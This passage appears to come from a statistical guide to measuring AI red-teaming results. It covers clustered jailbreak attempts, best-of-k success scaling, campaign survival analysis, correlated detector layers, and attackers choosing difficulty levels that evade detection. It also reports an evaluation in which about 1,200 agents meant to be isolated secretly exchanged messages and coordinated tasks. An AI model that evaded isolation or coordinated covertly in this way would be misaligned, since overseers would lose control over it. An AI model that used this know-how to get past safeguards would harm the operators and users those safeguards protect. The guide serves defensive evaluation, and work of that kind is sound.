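| DROP | questions on one passage | 16.4 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H | questions on one passage | 3.3 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| MGSM | one maths problem in ten languages | 10 | 1.88 | 0.28 |

The range is wide even between two reading tests, so a red team can't safely use a value from somebody else's benchmark. The DROP figure is probably too high because its clusters vary in size. MGSM is the closest to the common red-team practice of translating or rephrasing one harmful request many times.

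A team can estimate the design effect from its own results by comparing the success rates of its templates. In the example with 20 samples per template and an overall rate of 10%, the standard deviation of the template rates would be 6.7 percentage points if all attempts were independent. With a $\rho$ of 0.3, it is 17.4 points. The design effect is the ratio of the two variances, 6.7.

At a sampling temperature of zero, the model always picks its most probable next word, so repeats of a prompt are nearly identical and $\rho$ moves towards 1. This also tests the model at a setting that users may never encounter. In Miller's even-spread example, a temperature of zero triples the variance between questions, because a question that the model used to get right 60% of the time now counts as always right.

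### Why 149 doesn't belong in an exact interval

Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval, because that interval requires a whole number of independent attempts and an effective sample size only summarizes a variance. Suppose the team records ten successes in 1,000 attempts. Dividing both numbers by 6.7 gives 1.49 successes in 149 attempts. Rounding down to one success gives an upper limit of 3.7%, and rounding up to two gives 4.8%.

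The difficulty isn't only one of rounding. Two sets of templates can have the same average success rate and the same $\rho$ but different chances of producing no successes at all. If none of the 1,000 attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate depends on how vulnerability varies between templates:

| Assumption | Upper bound after no successes |
|---|---|
| All attempts independent | 0.3% |
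| ρ = 0.3, success probabilities follow a beta distribution | 1.0% |
| ρ = 0.3, most templates never work and a few work about 31% of the time | 1.8% |
| 149 independent attempts | 2.0% |

Using 149 gives a bound that is too cautious in both clustered cases, by a factor of almost two in the first, but it is much closer to the truth than the bound of 0.3%. Clustering always makes a run without successes more likely at a given success rate, so a team that ignores it will make a system look safer than the evidence supports.

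### Beta-binomial models

The second row of that table comes from a beta-binomial model, which Kaur recommends for clustered attempts. The model gives each template its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The probability of $x$ successes in $m$ samples of one template is

$$\Pr(x) = \binom{m}{x}\frac{B(x+a,\;m-x+b)}{B(a,b)},\qquad a=\frac{p(1-\rho)}{\rho},\quad b=\frac{(1-p)(1-\rho)}{\rho},$$

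where $B$ is the beta function. The team can estimate $p$ and $\rho$ by maximum likelihood and use the likelihood-ratio method to get an interval for $p$.

The team can also check the fitted model by counting the templates that never succeeded. With independent attempts and a success rate of 10%, about six of the 50 templates would have no success in 20 samples each. A beta-binomial model with the same success rate and a $\rho$ of 0.3 predicts about 28. If the team counts 30, it has good reason to reject independence.

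When no attempt succeeds, the data contain no information about $\rho$. The team then has to take a value from an earlier test of similar attacks and report how the bound changes with $\rho$.

### Cluster-robust errors and resampling

Cluster-robust standard errors don't require a model of how success probabilities vary. Miller's version starts with the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of attempts in the same cluster:

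$$\operatorname{SE}^2 = \operatorname{SE}_{\text{ordinary}}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the outcome of attempt $i$ in cluster $c$, and $\bar s$ is the overall rate. At a rate of 10%, two successes in the same cluster contribute 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to the sum, two failures contribute 0.01, and one of each contributes −0.09. These terms roughly cancel if the successes are scattered at random, but if the successes are concentrated in a few templates, the positive terms dominate and the standard error grows.

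When the clusters are equal in size, the team can get almost the same standard error by computing one success rate per template and treating the 50 rates as the data. The rates have a standard deviation of 17.4 points, and dividing that by the square root of 50 gives 2.46 points again. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles data in this form, including repeated samples of one item.

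These methods are unreliable with few clusters, however many attempts each contains. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against standard errors based on the central limit theorem for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. For clustered data, it is better to apply that threshold to the number of clusters than to the number of attempts. A common partial remedy is to replace the multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one from the $t$ distribution, which is 2.01 for 50 clusters, 2.26 for ten and 3.18 for four. But when no attempt succeeds, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width whatever the multiplier.

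A team can estimate the uncertainty in a d90 with a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters, as METR did with its task families. In the example, each draw of a template includes all 20 of its attempts. Resampling the 1,000 attempts individually would break up the clusters and give the interval for independent attempts. If the clusters are nested, such as samples within prompts within templates, the team has to resample at least the outermost level.

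Clustering can also help a team compare two systems. If the team runs the same templates on both and the template rates have a correlation of 0.5 between systems, the errors partly cancel out. With a standard error of 2.46 points for each system, the standard error of the difference is 2.46 points, compared with 3.47 for separate sets of templates. The team gets this benefit by calculating the difference for each template and then averaging the differences.

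### An example with pooled attempts

*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026) gives a confidence interval with most of its attack success rates, which is unusual. The attacks were questions about a passage of text, written to make a model give an answer that the passage doesn't support. Eight attacker models each wrote three types of question about the same 500 passages, and two target models answered them, giving 24,000 responses.

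For the most successful type of question, the attack success rate against the smaller target was 7.60%, with an interval of 6.82% to 8.46%. The interval uses Wilson's method, which assumes independent attempts, and its width matches a sample of 4,000, or 500 passages times eight attackers. The calculation therefore treats the eight questions about each passage as independent. If the correlation $\rho$ between outcomes within a passage were 0.1, the interval should be about 30% wider, and if it were 0.3, about 76% wider.

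Attempts are also clustered by attacker model. Over all types of question, the success rate against the smaller target was 5.52%, with a published interval of 5.12% to 5.94%, but the rates for individual attackers ranged from 2.47% to 10.27%. For estimating how often attacker models of this general sort succeed, the sample is only eight models. An interval calculated from their published rates runs from about 3.3% to 7.7%, which is five times as wide as the published one. The narrower interval would be closer to right for a claim about these eight attackers only.

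The significance test for differences between question types also seems to count each response once for every judge that labelled it, since its 64,000 paired observations equal 500 passages times eight attackers, two targets and eight judges. The main finding probably holds, because the gap between 7.60% and 3.85% is over four standard errors even with a design effect of 3.1. But the reported significance level is much too extreme, and smaller differences tested in the same way might not remain significant after correction.

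### Curves for groups of attacks

A detection curve can include clusters through a mixed model, which adds a random shift for each group to the usual regression:

$$\operatorname{logit} P = \beta_0 - \beta_1 d + u_j,\qquad u_j \sim N(0,\omega^2)$$

The shift $u_j$ makes every attack in family $j$ easier or harder to detect than its difficulty rating suggests, and $\omega$ measures how much the families differ. The same equation can include a second random shift for the red-teamer, even if every red-teamer used every family.

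With a mixed model, the team has to decide which d90 it wants. The worked curve from the hit/miss method has a slope of 0.691 and a d90 of 1.82. If that curve describes a typical family and $\omega$ is 1, the average detection probability over all families falls to 90% at a difficulty of about 1.3, because averaging over the shifts flattens the curve. One family in 20 has a shift below −1.645, which puts its d90 below −0.6, so the detector catches fewer than 90% of even the easiest attacks in that family. These differences would remain even if the team knew the coefficients exactly.

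In a real case of this kind from the Department of Defense handbook, analysts pooled inspections of four different engine disks. The average curve gives an a50 of 14 thousandths of an inch and an a90 of 60. Treating all the results as one inspection gives an a90/95 of 132. But the separate curves for the four disks hardly fit within the confidence bounds around their average, and the average doesn't describe any of them, so more than one new inspection in 20 could have an a90 above 132. When the handbook's analysts instead computed bounds for a future inspection, the a90/95 rose to 788, six times the pooled figure.

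In another of the handbook's examples, four inspections of the same 92 specimens produced four curves that all lay within the bounds of the combined curve, so the handbook considers it reasonable to base decisions on the pooled data. Its software still records the number of specimens separately from the number of observations.

A red team can make the same check by plotting a curve for each attack family or red-teamer over the pooled curve. If the separate curves lie far apart, the pooled d90/95 reflects how precisely the team has estimated an average, but an operator needs to know how the detector will perform against the next family. With four families, a team can see that they differ but can't estimate $\omega$ well, so the bound for a new family will be very wide.

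### Runs that communicate

Automated red teams often launch many copies of an AI agent at once and count each run as an independent trial. This can be wrong even when the organisers intend the runs to be separate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, METR, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents. The agents were all meant to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

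The outcomes of these runs were almost certainly not independent. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine received tasks that originated with a single coordinating agent. Some agents also took part in experiments that risked failure on their own task to gain information for the others, so one run's failure could contribute to another's success.

In a group that large, even weak correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size. With 1,200 runs in one cluster, a $\rho$ of 0.01 reduces it to 92, and a $\rho$ of 0.05 reduces it to 20. The team also can't estimate $\rho$ from a single group, because there is no second group to compare it with. Communication between agents may also change the success rate itself. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone, so a rate from communicating agents would overestimate what one isolated agent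 can do.

A team can run several smaller batches at different times, with no storage or services shared between batches, and treat each batch as one cluster. It should also check the logs for contact between runs before counting them as separate trials.

### Defences that fail together

Independence matters for defences as well as for attempts. Suppose an operator screens inputs with one detector and outputs with another, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their misses were independent, only 1% of attacks would get past both. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee showed why this calculation is usually too optimistic. They studied critical software for which several teams write the same program separately, in the hope that the versions won't all fail on the same input. Some inputs are harder than others for every team, so the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent,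 even if the teams never communicate.

The argument carries over to attacks. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a layer misses attack $x$, and suppose that it is the same for both layers. For any one attack, the two misses are independent, so both layers miss it with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over attacks gives

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the 1% from the simple calculation. The second is positive whenever attacks differ in difficulty. For example:

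| Attacks | Share | One layer misses | Both layers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 2.5% | 0.06% |
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 16% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 3.25% |

The two layers together miss over three times as many attacks as multiplying their average miss rates would predict. A third layer of the same kind would lower the combined miss rate to 1.3%, while the same calculation would predict 0.1%. An attacker who sends only hard attacks gets past both layers 16% of the time.

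If the layers have different weaknesses, the extra term is the covariance between their miss probabilities, which can be negative. Suppose that 20% of attacks are hard only for the first layer, another 20% are hard only for the second, and each layer again misses 40% of the attacks that are hard for it and 2.5% of the rest. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, but both miss only 0.44%, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. An operator therefore gains more from a second detector that misses different attacks than from a slightly more accurate one that misses the same attacks.

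Detectors with different designs can still miss the same attacks. Waibl and colleagues tested pictures made of keyboard characters, and these got past most detectors of both types. If a specialised detector and a general-purpose model each had the median miss rate for its type, about half of these attacks would get past both, even if their errors were otherwise independent.

With a detection curve for each layer, the analyst can multiply the miss probabilities at each difficulty before averaging, which solves part of the problem. The result will still be too low if some attacks of the same difficulty are hard for both layers, or if developers trained both on the same data. The most reliable approach is to send every test attack through both layers, record both verdicts even when the first layer would have blocked the attack, and count the attacks that both miss. In a test of 1,000 independent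 attacks on the two layers in the table, the team should expect about 33 attacks to get past both layers, instead of ten.

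## Success over repeated and adaptive attempts

An attacker whose attempt fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and the probability of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. For a $p$ of 1%, this gives 9.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. The formula can overstate the chance of success when $p$ is an average over prompts. Suppose a red team tries many harmful prompts once each and 1% of them succeed. If those prompts always succeed and the rest never do, an attacker who picks one prompt at random and tries it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, not 63%.

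### Why the average misleads

The table compares three hypothetical systems on which 1% of single attempts succeed. In the left column, every prompt has the same 1% chance of succeeding. In the middle column, the chances follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9, so most are close to zero and a few are large. In the right column, one prompt in 100 always works and the rest never do.

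| Attempts per prompt | Every prompt at 1% | Beta(0.1, 9.9) | One in 100 always works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% | 1% |

A test with one attempt per prompt can't tell these systems apart, so the team has to try each prompt several times. The middle column comes from the beta-binomial model. With parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

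$$1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} = 1-\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}.$$

Each factor in the product is the probability that the next attempt fails after $j$ failures. In the example, the chance of success is 1% on the first attempt but 0.09% after 100 failures. It falls because the easy prompts have already succeeded and those that remain are mostly hard, not because any prompt has become harder.

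Using the average success probability can overstate the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, but never understate it. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the failure probability $(1-p)^k$ bends upwards as a function of $p$, so its average over several values of $p$ is never below its value at the average $p$. For example, if two prompts have success probabilities of 0% and 2%, the chances that 100 attempts all fail are 100% and 13%, which average 57%. For a single prompt with a 1% success probability, the chance is only 37%.

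If the chance of success differs between attack templates and not between requests, an attacker can do better by using a new template for every attempt. With the beta distribution above, 100 attempts with one randomly chosen template have a 22% chance of at least one success. One attempt with each of 100 templates has a 63% chance, because each attempt then has the average probability of success, independently of the others. Changing templates won't help with a request that the model refuses in any wording.

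### One-shot rates and best-of-k rates

A one-shot rate is the share of prompts that succeed on a single attempt, and a best-of-$k$ rate is the share that succeed at least once in $k$ attempts. Published papers call both attack success rates, and Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison that mixes the two. Huang and colleagues reported success rates on Llama 2 13B of 89% for their own attack and 31% for GCG, an established method. For their own attack, they generated 392 responses to each prompt and judged the one that a scoring model selected as most promising, but they judged only one response per prompt for GCG. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the number of tries could account for much or all of the gap.

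Chouldechova and colleagues then sampled 49 responses to each of 100 prompts at each of many settings. The one-shot success rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the responses are). The best-of-49 rate rose with temperature because more prompts moved from almost no chance of success to a small one. As in the table above, the distribution of success rates across prompts changed while the average hardly did.

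They also sampled 50 responses from Llama 2 7B, an old model, to each of 160 unmodified prompts at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. In an earlier comparison on the same prompts, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% with about 50 tries, and most stayed below 60%. Different judges scored the two studies, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a new attack should have to beat plain resampling with the same number of tries.

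The 83% is probably too high as a measure of harm, because many of the prompts, which come from Chu and colleagues' comparison, are not clearly harmful. Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of failed responses and its errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of accepting at least one of 50 failed responses.

The number of tries can also change which attack looks stronger. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack with the lower success rate on a single try overtook the other by the 15th try. After 1,000 tries, it had succeeded on 93% of prompts, compared with 75% for the other.

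Another common figure is the success rate of the single best attack out of several. If two attacks each work on a different half of the prompts, the best single attack has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every prompt. Choosing the best attack on the same prompts used to measure its success rate inflates that rate. If ten equally good attacks each have a true rate of 20%, the best of them will score about 26% on average in a test with 100 prompts.

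### Where power laws come from

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found that the best-of-$k$ rate followed a regular pattern over thousands of tries:

$$-\ln(\text{ASR}_k) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

When the rate is close to 100%, the left-hand side nearly equals the share of prompts that have not yet succeeded. Each tenfold increase in tries then multiplies that share by $10^{-b}$. If $b$ is 0.3, the share roughly halves.

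This power law is puzzling because the chance that any one prompt keeps failing should fall exponentially with the number of attempts. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row and a 0.004% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analysed the data of Hughes and colleagues on 159 prompts and found the expected exponential decline on individual prompts, but a power law in the average across prompts for most models.

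The explanation is a heavy tail of prompts with very small chances of success. After $k$ tries, most prompts with a chance well above $1/k$ have succeeded, so the remaining ones mostly have chances around or below $1/k$. If the density of prompts near $p = 0$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, with constant $C$, the share still unbroken is approximately

$$\int_0^\infty C\,p^{\,b-1}e^{-kp}\,dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

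where $e^{-kp}$ approximates $(1-p)^k$ for small $p$. If chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, $b$ is 1 and the exact unbroken share is $1/(k+1)$, which is 10% after nine tries and 1% after 99. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: a power law in the average requires a tail of this shape.

One model in the data, Llama 3 8B, had no such tail. Every prompt succeeded within the available number of tries, and the average improved faster than any power law. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, give a formula that covers both cases. If the hardest prompts have a chance of success near $p_{\min}$, the unbroken share at large $k$ is proportional to

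$$e^{-\mu k}\,k^{-\nu}, \qquad \mu = -\ln(1-p_{\min}),$$

where $\nu$ depends on how many prompts lie near that minimum. If some prompts are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, $\mu$ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the hardest prompts succeed 10% of the time, the exponential factor alone cuts the unbroken share a hundredfold every 44 tries. Halder and colleagues observed the faster pattern mainly when they used strong attacks on weaker models.

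*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes both parts of this account. It reports that success rates don't follow a clean power law, and that the switch to exponential growth is consistent with the limited size of the test sets. Any finite set of breakable prompts has a hardest prompt, and once $k$ is well above one divided by that prompt's chance of being broken on each attempt, the unbroken share must fall exponentially. A larger set would probably contain harder prompts and delay the switch. A sudden acceleration at the end of a curve may therefore reflect the 159 prompts in the test more than the requests that attackers will make.

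### Forecasts from few tries to many

A simple way to forecast the chance that a prompt succeeds at least once in $k$ tries is to estimate its chance of success per try, $p$, from a few tries and compute $1-(1-p)^k$. This forecast tends to be too low. A prompt with a 0.2% chance per try will usually produce no success in 100 tries, so both its estimated chance and the forecast are zero, but it would succeed at least once in 1,000 tries 86% of the time.

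Feng and colleagues instead fitted a beta distribution to the results for all prompts by maximum likelihood. At large $k$ the unbroken share is then proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$, so a rate measured with $n$ tries per prompt gives a forecast for $N$ tries:

$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Forecasts of the success rate at 1,000 tries, based on 100 tries, had an average error of 1.7 percentage points across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, compared with 12.0 for the simple method. Using only 40 of the 159 prompts raised the error to 2.9 points.

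These forecasts are good over a tenfold range when judged in percentage points, but less accurate as estimates of how many prompts remain unbroken. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the forecast was 96.4% and the actual rate 98.7%, so the forecast share of unbroken prompts was 2.7 times the real one. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error for a defender because it understates the risk. Feng and colleagues' formula implies that risk grows slowly with more tries when $\alpha$ is small, although they write that it grows quickly. A tenfold increase in tries breaks about a fifth of the remaining prompts if $\alpha$ is 0.1, and nine tenths if $\alpha$ is 1.

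Earlier forecasts had similar strengths and weaknesses. Hughes and colleagues fitted power laws to 1,000 attempts and extrapolated to 7,200, with errors of 6.3% for image attacks and 2.5% for audio attacks. Their forecasts were consistently too low for the models on which attacks eventually succeeded most often. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the exponent $b$ from the distribution of success probabilities across prompts instead of from the curve, which reduced its relative error about tenfold. But they showed this gain on synthetic data, where they knew the true exponent.

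A beta distribution can also be the wrong shape. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) had to add a group of prompts with zero chance of success, because some prompts succeeded on nearly every try and a large share never succeeded in 100. A forecast for many more tries can depend heavily on this assumption. Suppose 60% of prompts succeed within 100 tries and the fitted $\alpha$ is 0.3. The formula above predicts 90% after 10,000 tries, but if the other 40% are impossible to break with this method, the rate will stay at 60%. One hundred failures on a prompt can't show that it is impossible to break, because they are also compatible with a success chance of up to 3% per try.

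Developers have a related forecasting problem when many users each send different prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a sample of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest chance of a harmful response among tens of thousands. They assumed that $-\ln p$ falls as a power of $n$, where $p$ is the chance of a harmful response to the most dangerous of $n$ prompts, and fitted the relationship to the ten highest chances in the sample. If $p$ is one in a million for 100 prompts and one in 10,000 for 1,000 prompts, $-\log_{10} p$ falls by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases in $n$ give a $p$ of about 0.2% for 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for 100,000.

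Jones and colleagues used results from 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, 72% were that close, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of 50, so some forecasts were far off. Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability that it would give any harmful answer.

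Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose between a cheap attacker model and an expensive one on a fixed budget. The forecasts picked the better attacker 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner. When the two attackers' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. All the forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones and that nobody adapts to the model's responses.

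### Campaigns as trials

The attempts in a campaign build on one another, so they are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. The formulas for repeated tries assume both, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. An expert who sends 100 probes, each informed by the last, has produced one observation. To get another, the team must start again with a different expert, or with a new random seed for an automated attacker, and carry nothing over from the earlier campaign.

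When no attack succeeds, the upper bound on the success probability depends heavily on whether the team counts attempts or campaigns. Suppose ten experts send 100 probes each and none succeeds. If the team counts 1,000 independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on the probability that a single attempt succeeds is 0.3%. If it counts ten campaigns, the 95% upper bound on the probability that another campaign of the same kind would succeed is 26%.

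A few campaigns can still be strong evidence if they distinguish unsafe systems from safe ones. In an illustration from Kaur, a campaign would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, so one failed campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. If the prompts in a fixed benchmark succeed 0.1% of the time on an unsafe system and 0.05% on an acceptable one, about 4,400 of them would have to fail, with no successes, to reduce the odds as much. But if the campaign would break an acceptable system 85% of the time and an unsafe one still 90%, even five failed campaigns divide the odds by only 7.6.

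To estimate the 90% figure, the team has to run the same kind of campaign against a reference system it knows is unsafe. Kaur observes that developers often build such systems but almost never report how often their red teams break them.

Defences that hold up against a fixed set of attacks have often failed once attackers could study them and adapt. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much adaptation helps an attacker against AI agents that can use tools. It compared single requests with an automated attacker that revised its messages in response to the agent's answers, using 44 harmful tasks in four wordings each. The attacker could try up to ten plans per task, each with up to ten messages. On one target, Qwen3-Next, the average score for completing the harmful task rose from 35% with single requests to 73% with the adaptive attacker.

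Part of this gain comes from the extra tries, since the single requests had only one. With five plans, the score was 68%. A different adaptive method, designed for chatbots, scored 27% with five plans, which is lower than the score for single requests. An adaptive test can therefore be weaker than a fixed one, so reporting only that the attackers were adaptive does not show that they were effective.

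Later steps of an adaptive attack may also contribute little. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) examined a method that refines each attack over several steps. The first step produced 247 of the method's 477 successes on Claude Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1. The study concludes that further refinement has diminishing returns, but success would also become rarer at each step if refinement had no effect and the easy prompts succeeded first. The team could separate these explanations by taking prompts that have resisted several steps and comparing one more refinement with a fresh, unrefined attempt.

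### Time to first success

Campaigns vary in length, so a success rate alone doesn't show how much work each one took. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can estimate the probability of success as a function of effort. It can also use campaigns that never succeeded, which are censored in the same way as detector scores at an upper limit.

Suppose ten experts attack a system for up to ten hours each. Three succeed, after 2, 5 and 9 hours. One has to leave after 4 hours and another after 6, and the other five use all ten hours without success. The successful campaigns took 5.3 hours on average, but reporting this as the time needed to break the system would be wrong because it ignores the seven campaigns that failed.

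The Kaplan–Meier method multiplies the chances of getting past each success time, using only the campaigns still running at that point:

| Hour of success | Campaigns still running | Share that get past it | Estimated share still unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 5 | 8 | 7/8 | 79% |
| 9 | 6 | 5/6 | 66% |

The estimated probability of success within ten hours is therefore 34%, slightly above the raw 3 out of 10, because two experts stopped early. If the chance of success per hour is constant, dividing the 76 hours that all ten experts spent by the three successes gives a simpler estimate of 25 hours per success, almost five times as long as the average successful campaign.

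The method assumes that experts who stop early would have been as likely to succeed as those who continued. This is reasonable when someone leaves for an unrelated reason, such as a meeting. But if many experts quit because the system seems unbreakable, the estimated success probability will be too high.

Talokar and colleagues apply the same analysis with the number of plans in place of hours. They call the probability of success within $s$ plans the discovery curve and add up its values from the first plan to the last. Suppose 60% of attacks on each of two systems succeed within ten plans. The total is 6.0 if all the successes on the first system come with the first plan, and 0.6 if all those on the second come with the tenth. The final success rate is the same, but the second system requires far more effort from attackers.

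To estimate what a defence or a language contributes, they use a Cox model:

$$h(s\mid x) = h_0(s)\,e^{\beta x}$$

The hazard $h$ is the probability that plan $s$ succeeds given that all earlier plans failed, $h_0$ is the hazard without the feature, and $x$ is 1 when the feature is present. A new defence with an $e^{\beta}$ of 0.5 halves the hazard at every step. Talokar and colleagues give each harmful task its own $h_0$, so an easy task doesn't make the language it appears in look dangerous. They found that attacks in less widely used languages were not consistently more successful, although they were in many studies of chatbots.

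Effort can be hard to measure because red-teamers rarely record their hours. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) divided its red-teaming programme into blocks of time, counted the blocks in which participants sent queries, and chose the block length that best matched the hours some participants reported in a survey. It calculated the uncertainty by resampling. The survey answers may have overstated the time spent. Automated queries could also make a participant appear active when nobody was working, so a sensitivity analysis excluded queries sent much faster than a person could write them.

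The time to success also depends on what attackers share. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates attackers who follow one curve of success over time while safeguards work, and a faster one after somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. Attackers keep their progress when they switch curves. For example, if 100 hours against the safeguards achieve as much as 10 hours without them, the attacker continues from the 10-hour point of the faster curve. One publication speeds up every campaign still in progress, so the times to success are not independent even if the attackers have no direct contact.

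### Success before detection

Attackers may not get unlimited attempts, because a defence can catch them and stop them. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 20% chance of getting the attacker caught and stopped, and the two can't happen together. In the remaining 79% of cases, the attacker tries again. The probability of success before detection is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{\infty} 0.79^{\,j}\times 0.01 = \frac{0.01}{0.01+0.20} = 4.8\%.$$

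With 100 attempts and no detection, the same attacker would succeed 63% of the time. Detection shortens the average campaign to 4.8 attempts, so most campaigns end long before the small chances of success add up.

In general, if an attempt succeeds with probability $s$ and leads to detection with probability $c$, the attacker succeeds before being detected with probability $s/(s+c)$, which depends only on the ratio of $s$ to $c$. An attack with a 0.2% chance of success and a 1% chance of detection per attempt succeeds before being detected 17% of the time, and the campaign lasts 83 attempts on average. A red team that looks only for attacks with high success rates per attempt could miss it.

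If every flag stops the attacker, $c$ can be read off the detection curve at each attack difficulty. On the example curve from the hit/miss method, detection probability is 50% at difficulty 5 and 11% at difficulty 8. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success at both difficulties, the attacker succeeds before being stopped 2% of the time at difficulty 5 and 8% of the time at difficulty 8.

The figure of 4.8% depends on several assumptions:

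- Success and detection exclude each other. If they are independent and a flag blocks the action, only unflagged successes count, and the probability falls to 3.8%. If the flag comes too late to undo a success, it is 4.8% again.
- Detection stops the attacker at once. If the attacker gets ten more attempts before a reviewer acts, the probability rises to about 14%.
- The attacker can't return. With 20 accounts, each of which lasts until detection, the probability is 62%. The 20 accounts allow about 95 attempts in total, so the result is almost the same as for 100 attempts without detection. The defence then mainly adds the cost of new accounts, unless it can link them.
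- The chances stay the same from one attempt to the next. An attacker who learns from failures may become more successful or harder to detect, and a defender who has seen similar attempts may catch the next one sooner.
- Every prompt has the same chance of success. If half of the prompts have a 2% chance and half have none, the probability falls only slightly, to 4.5%. Variation matters less here than over 100 attempts because the campaigns are so short.

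A team can avoid most of these assumptions by running whole campaigns with detection switched on and recording whether each ends in success, detection or neither. Statisticians call success and detection competing risks. The team shouldn't treat caught attackers as censored in a Kaplan–Meier estimate, because that estimates how often they would have succeeded if nobody had stopped them. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and a 20% chance of detection, the estimated success probability would approach 100% as the number of attempts grew, although more than 95% of real campaigns would end in detection.

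## Applying a test result to real attackers

A detection curve gives the probability of detection at each difficulty, but an operator usually wants to know what share of real attacks the defence will catch. That share is an average of the curve, weighted by how often real attackers use attacks of each difficulty. A test's pooled rate is a similar average, but its weights come from the testers' mix of attacks.

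The table applies the worked curve from the hit/miss method to two invented groups of attackers:

| Difficulty | Detection probability | Share of casual attackers' attacks | Share of determined attackers' attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 70% | 10% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 50% | 8% | 30% |
| 8 | 11% | 2% | 40% |
| Overall detection | | 86% | 45% |

If the traffic changes, the team can recalculate the last row without making new attempts, but it needs to know the share of attacks at each difficulty. The operator's logs distort these shares because they contain only the attacks that somebody noticed. If the detector has flagged 94 attacks of difficulty 1 and 11 of difficulty 8, dividing each count by its detection probability suggests about 100 attacks of each kind. The second estimate is much less certain because it multiplies a small count by nine. The logs can't be used to estimate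 the number of attacks that the detector almost never flags.

### Attackers who choose

The average also treats the shares as fixed, but attackers can switch when their attacks fail. Someone who can produce attacks of difficulty 8 faces an 11% chance of detection, whatever everyone else sends. If the operator raised detection at difficulty 1 to 100%, overall detection of the casual group would rise from 86% to 90%, but this attacker's chance of detection would still be 11%.

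Evading the detector can make an attack less effective, so the hardest attack to detect isn't always the attacker's best choice. Suppose that unflagged attacks achieve their goal 60% of the time at difficulty 1, 50% at difficulty 3, 40% at difficulty 5 and 15% at difficulty 8. The chances of both escaping detection and succeeding are then 4%, 10%, 20% and 13%. An attacker who knows this will choose difficulty 5 and succeed 20% of the time, while the casual group's mix of attacks succeeds 6% of the time. The operator would gain most from better detection around difficulty 5, even though few casual attacks are that hard.

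Real detectors can have much larger gaps between the average and the attacker's best choice. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors that look for signs of an attack in a language model's internal computations. They used 12 families of published jailbreaks and set the thresholds on messages from real chatbot users, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5%. One detector, MTK, had these results on four models:

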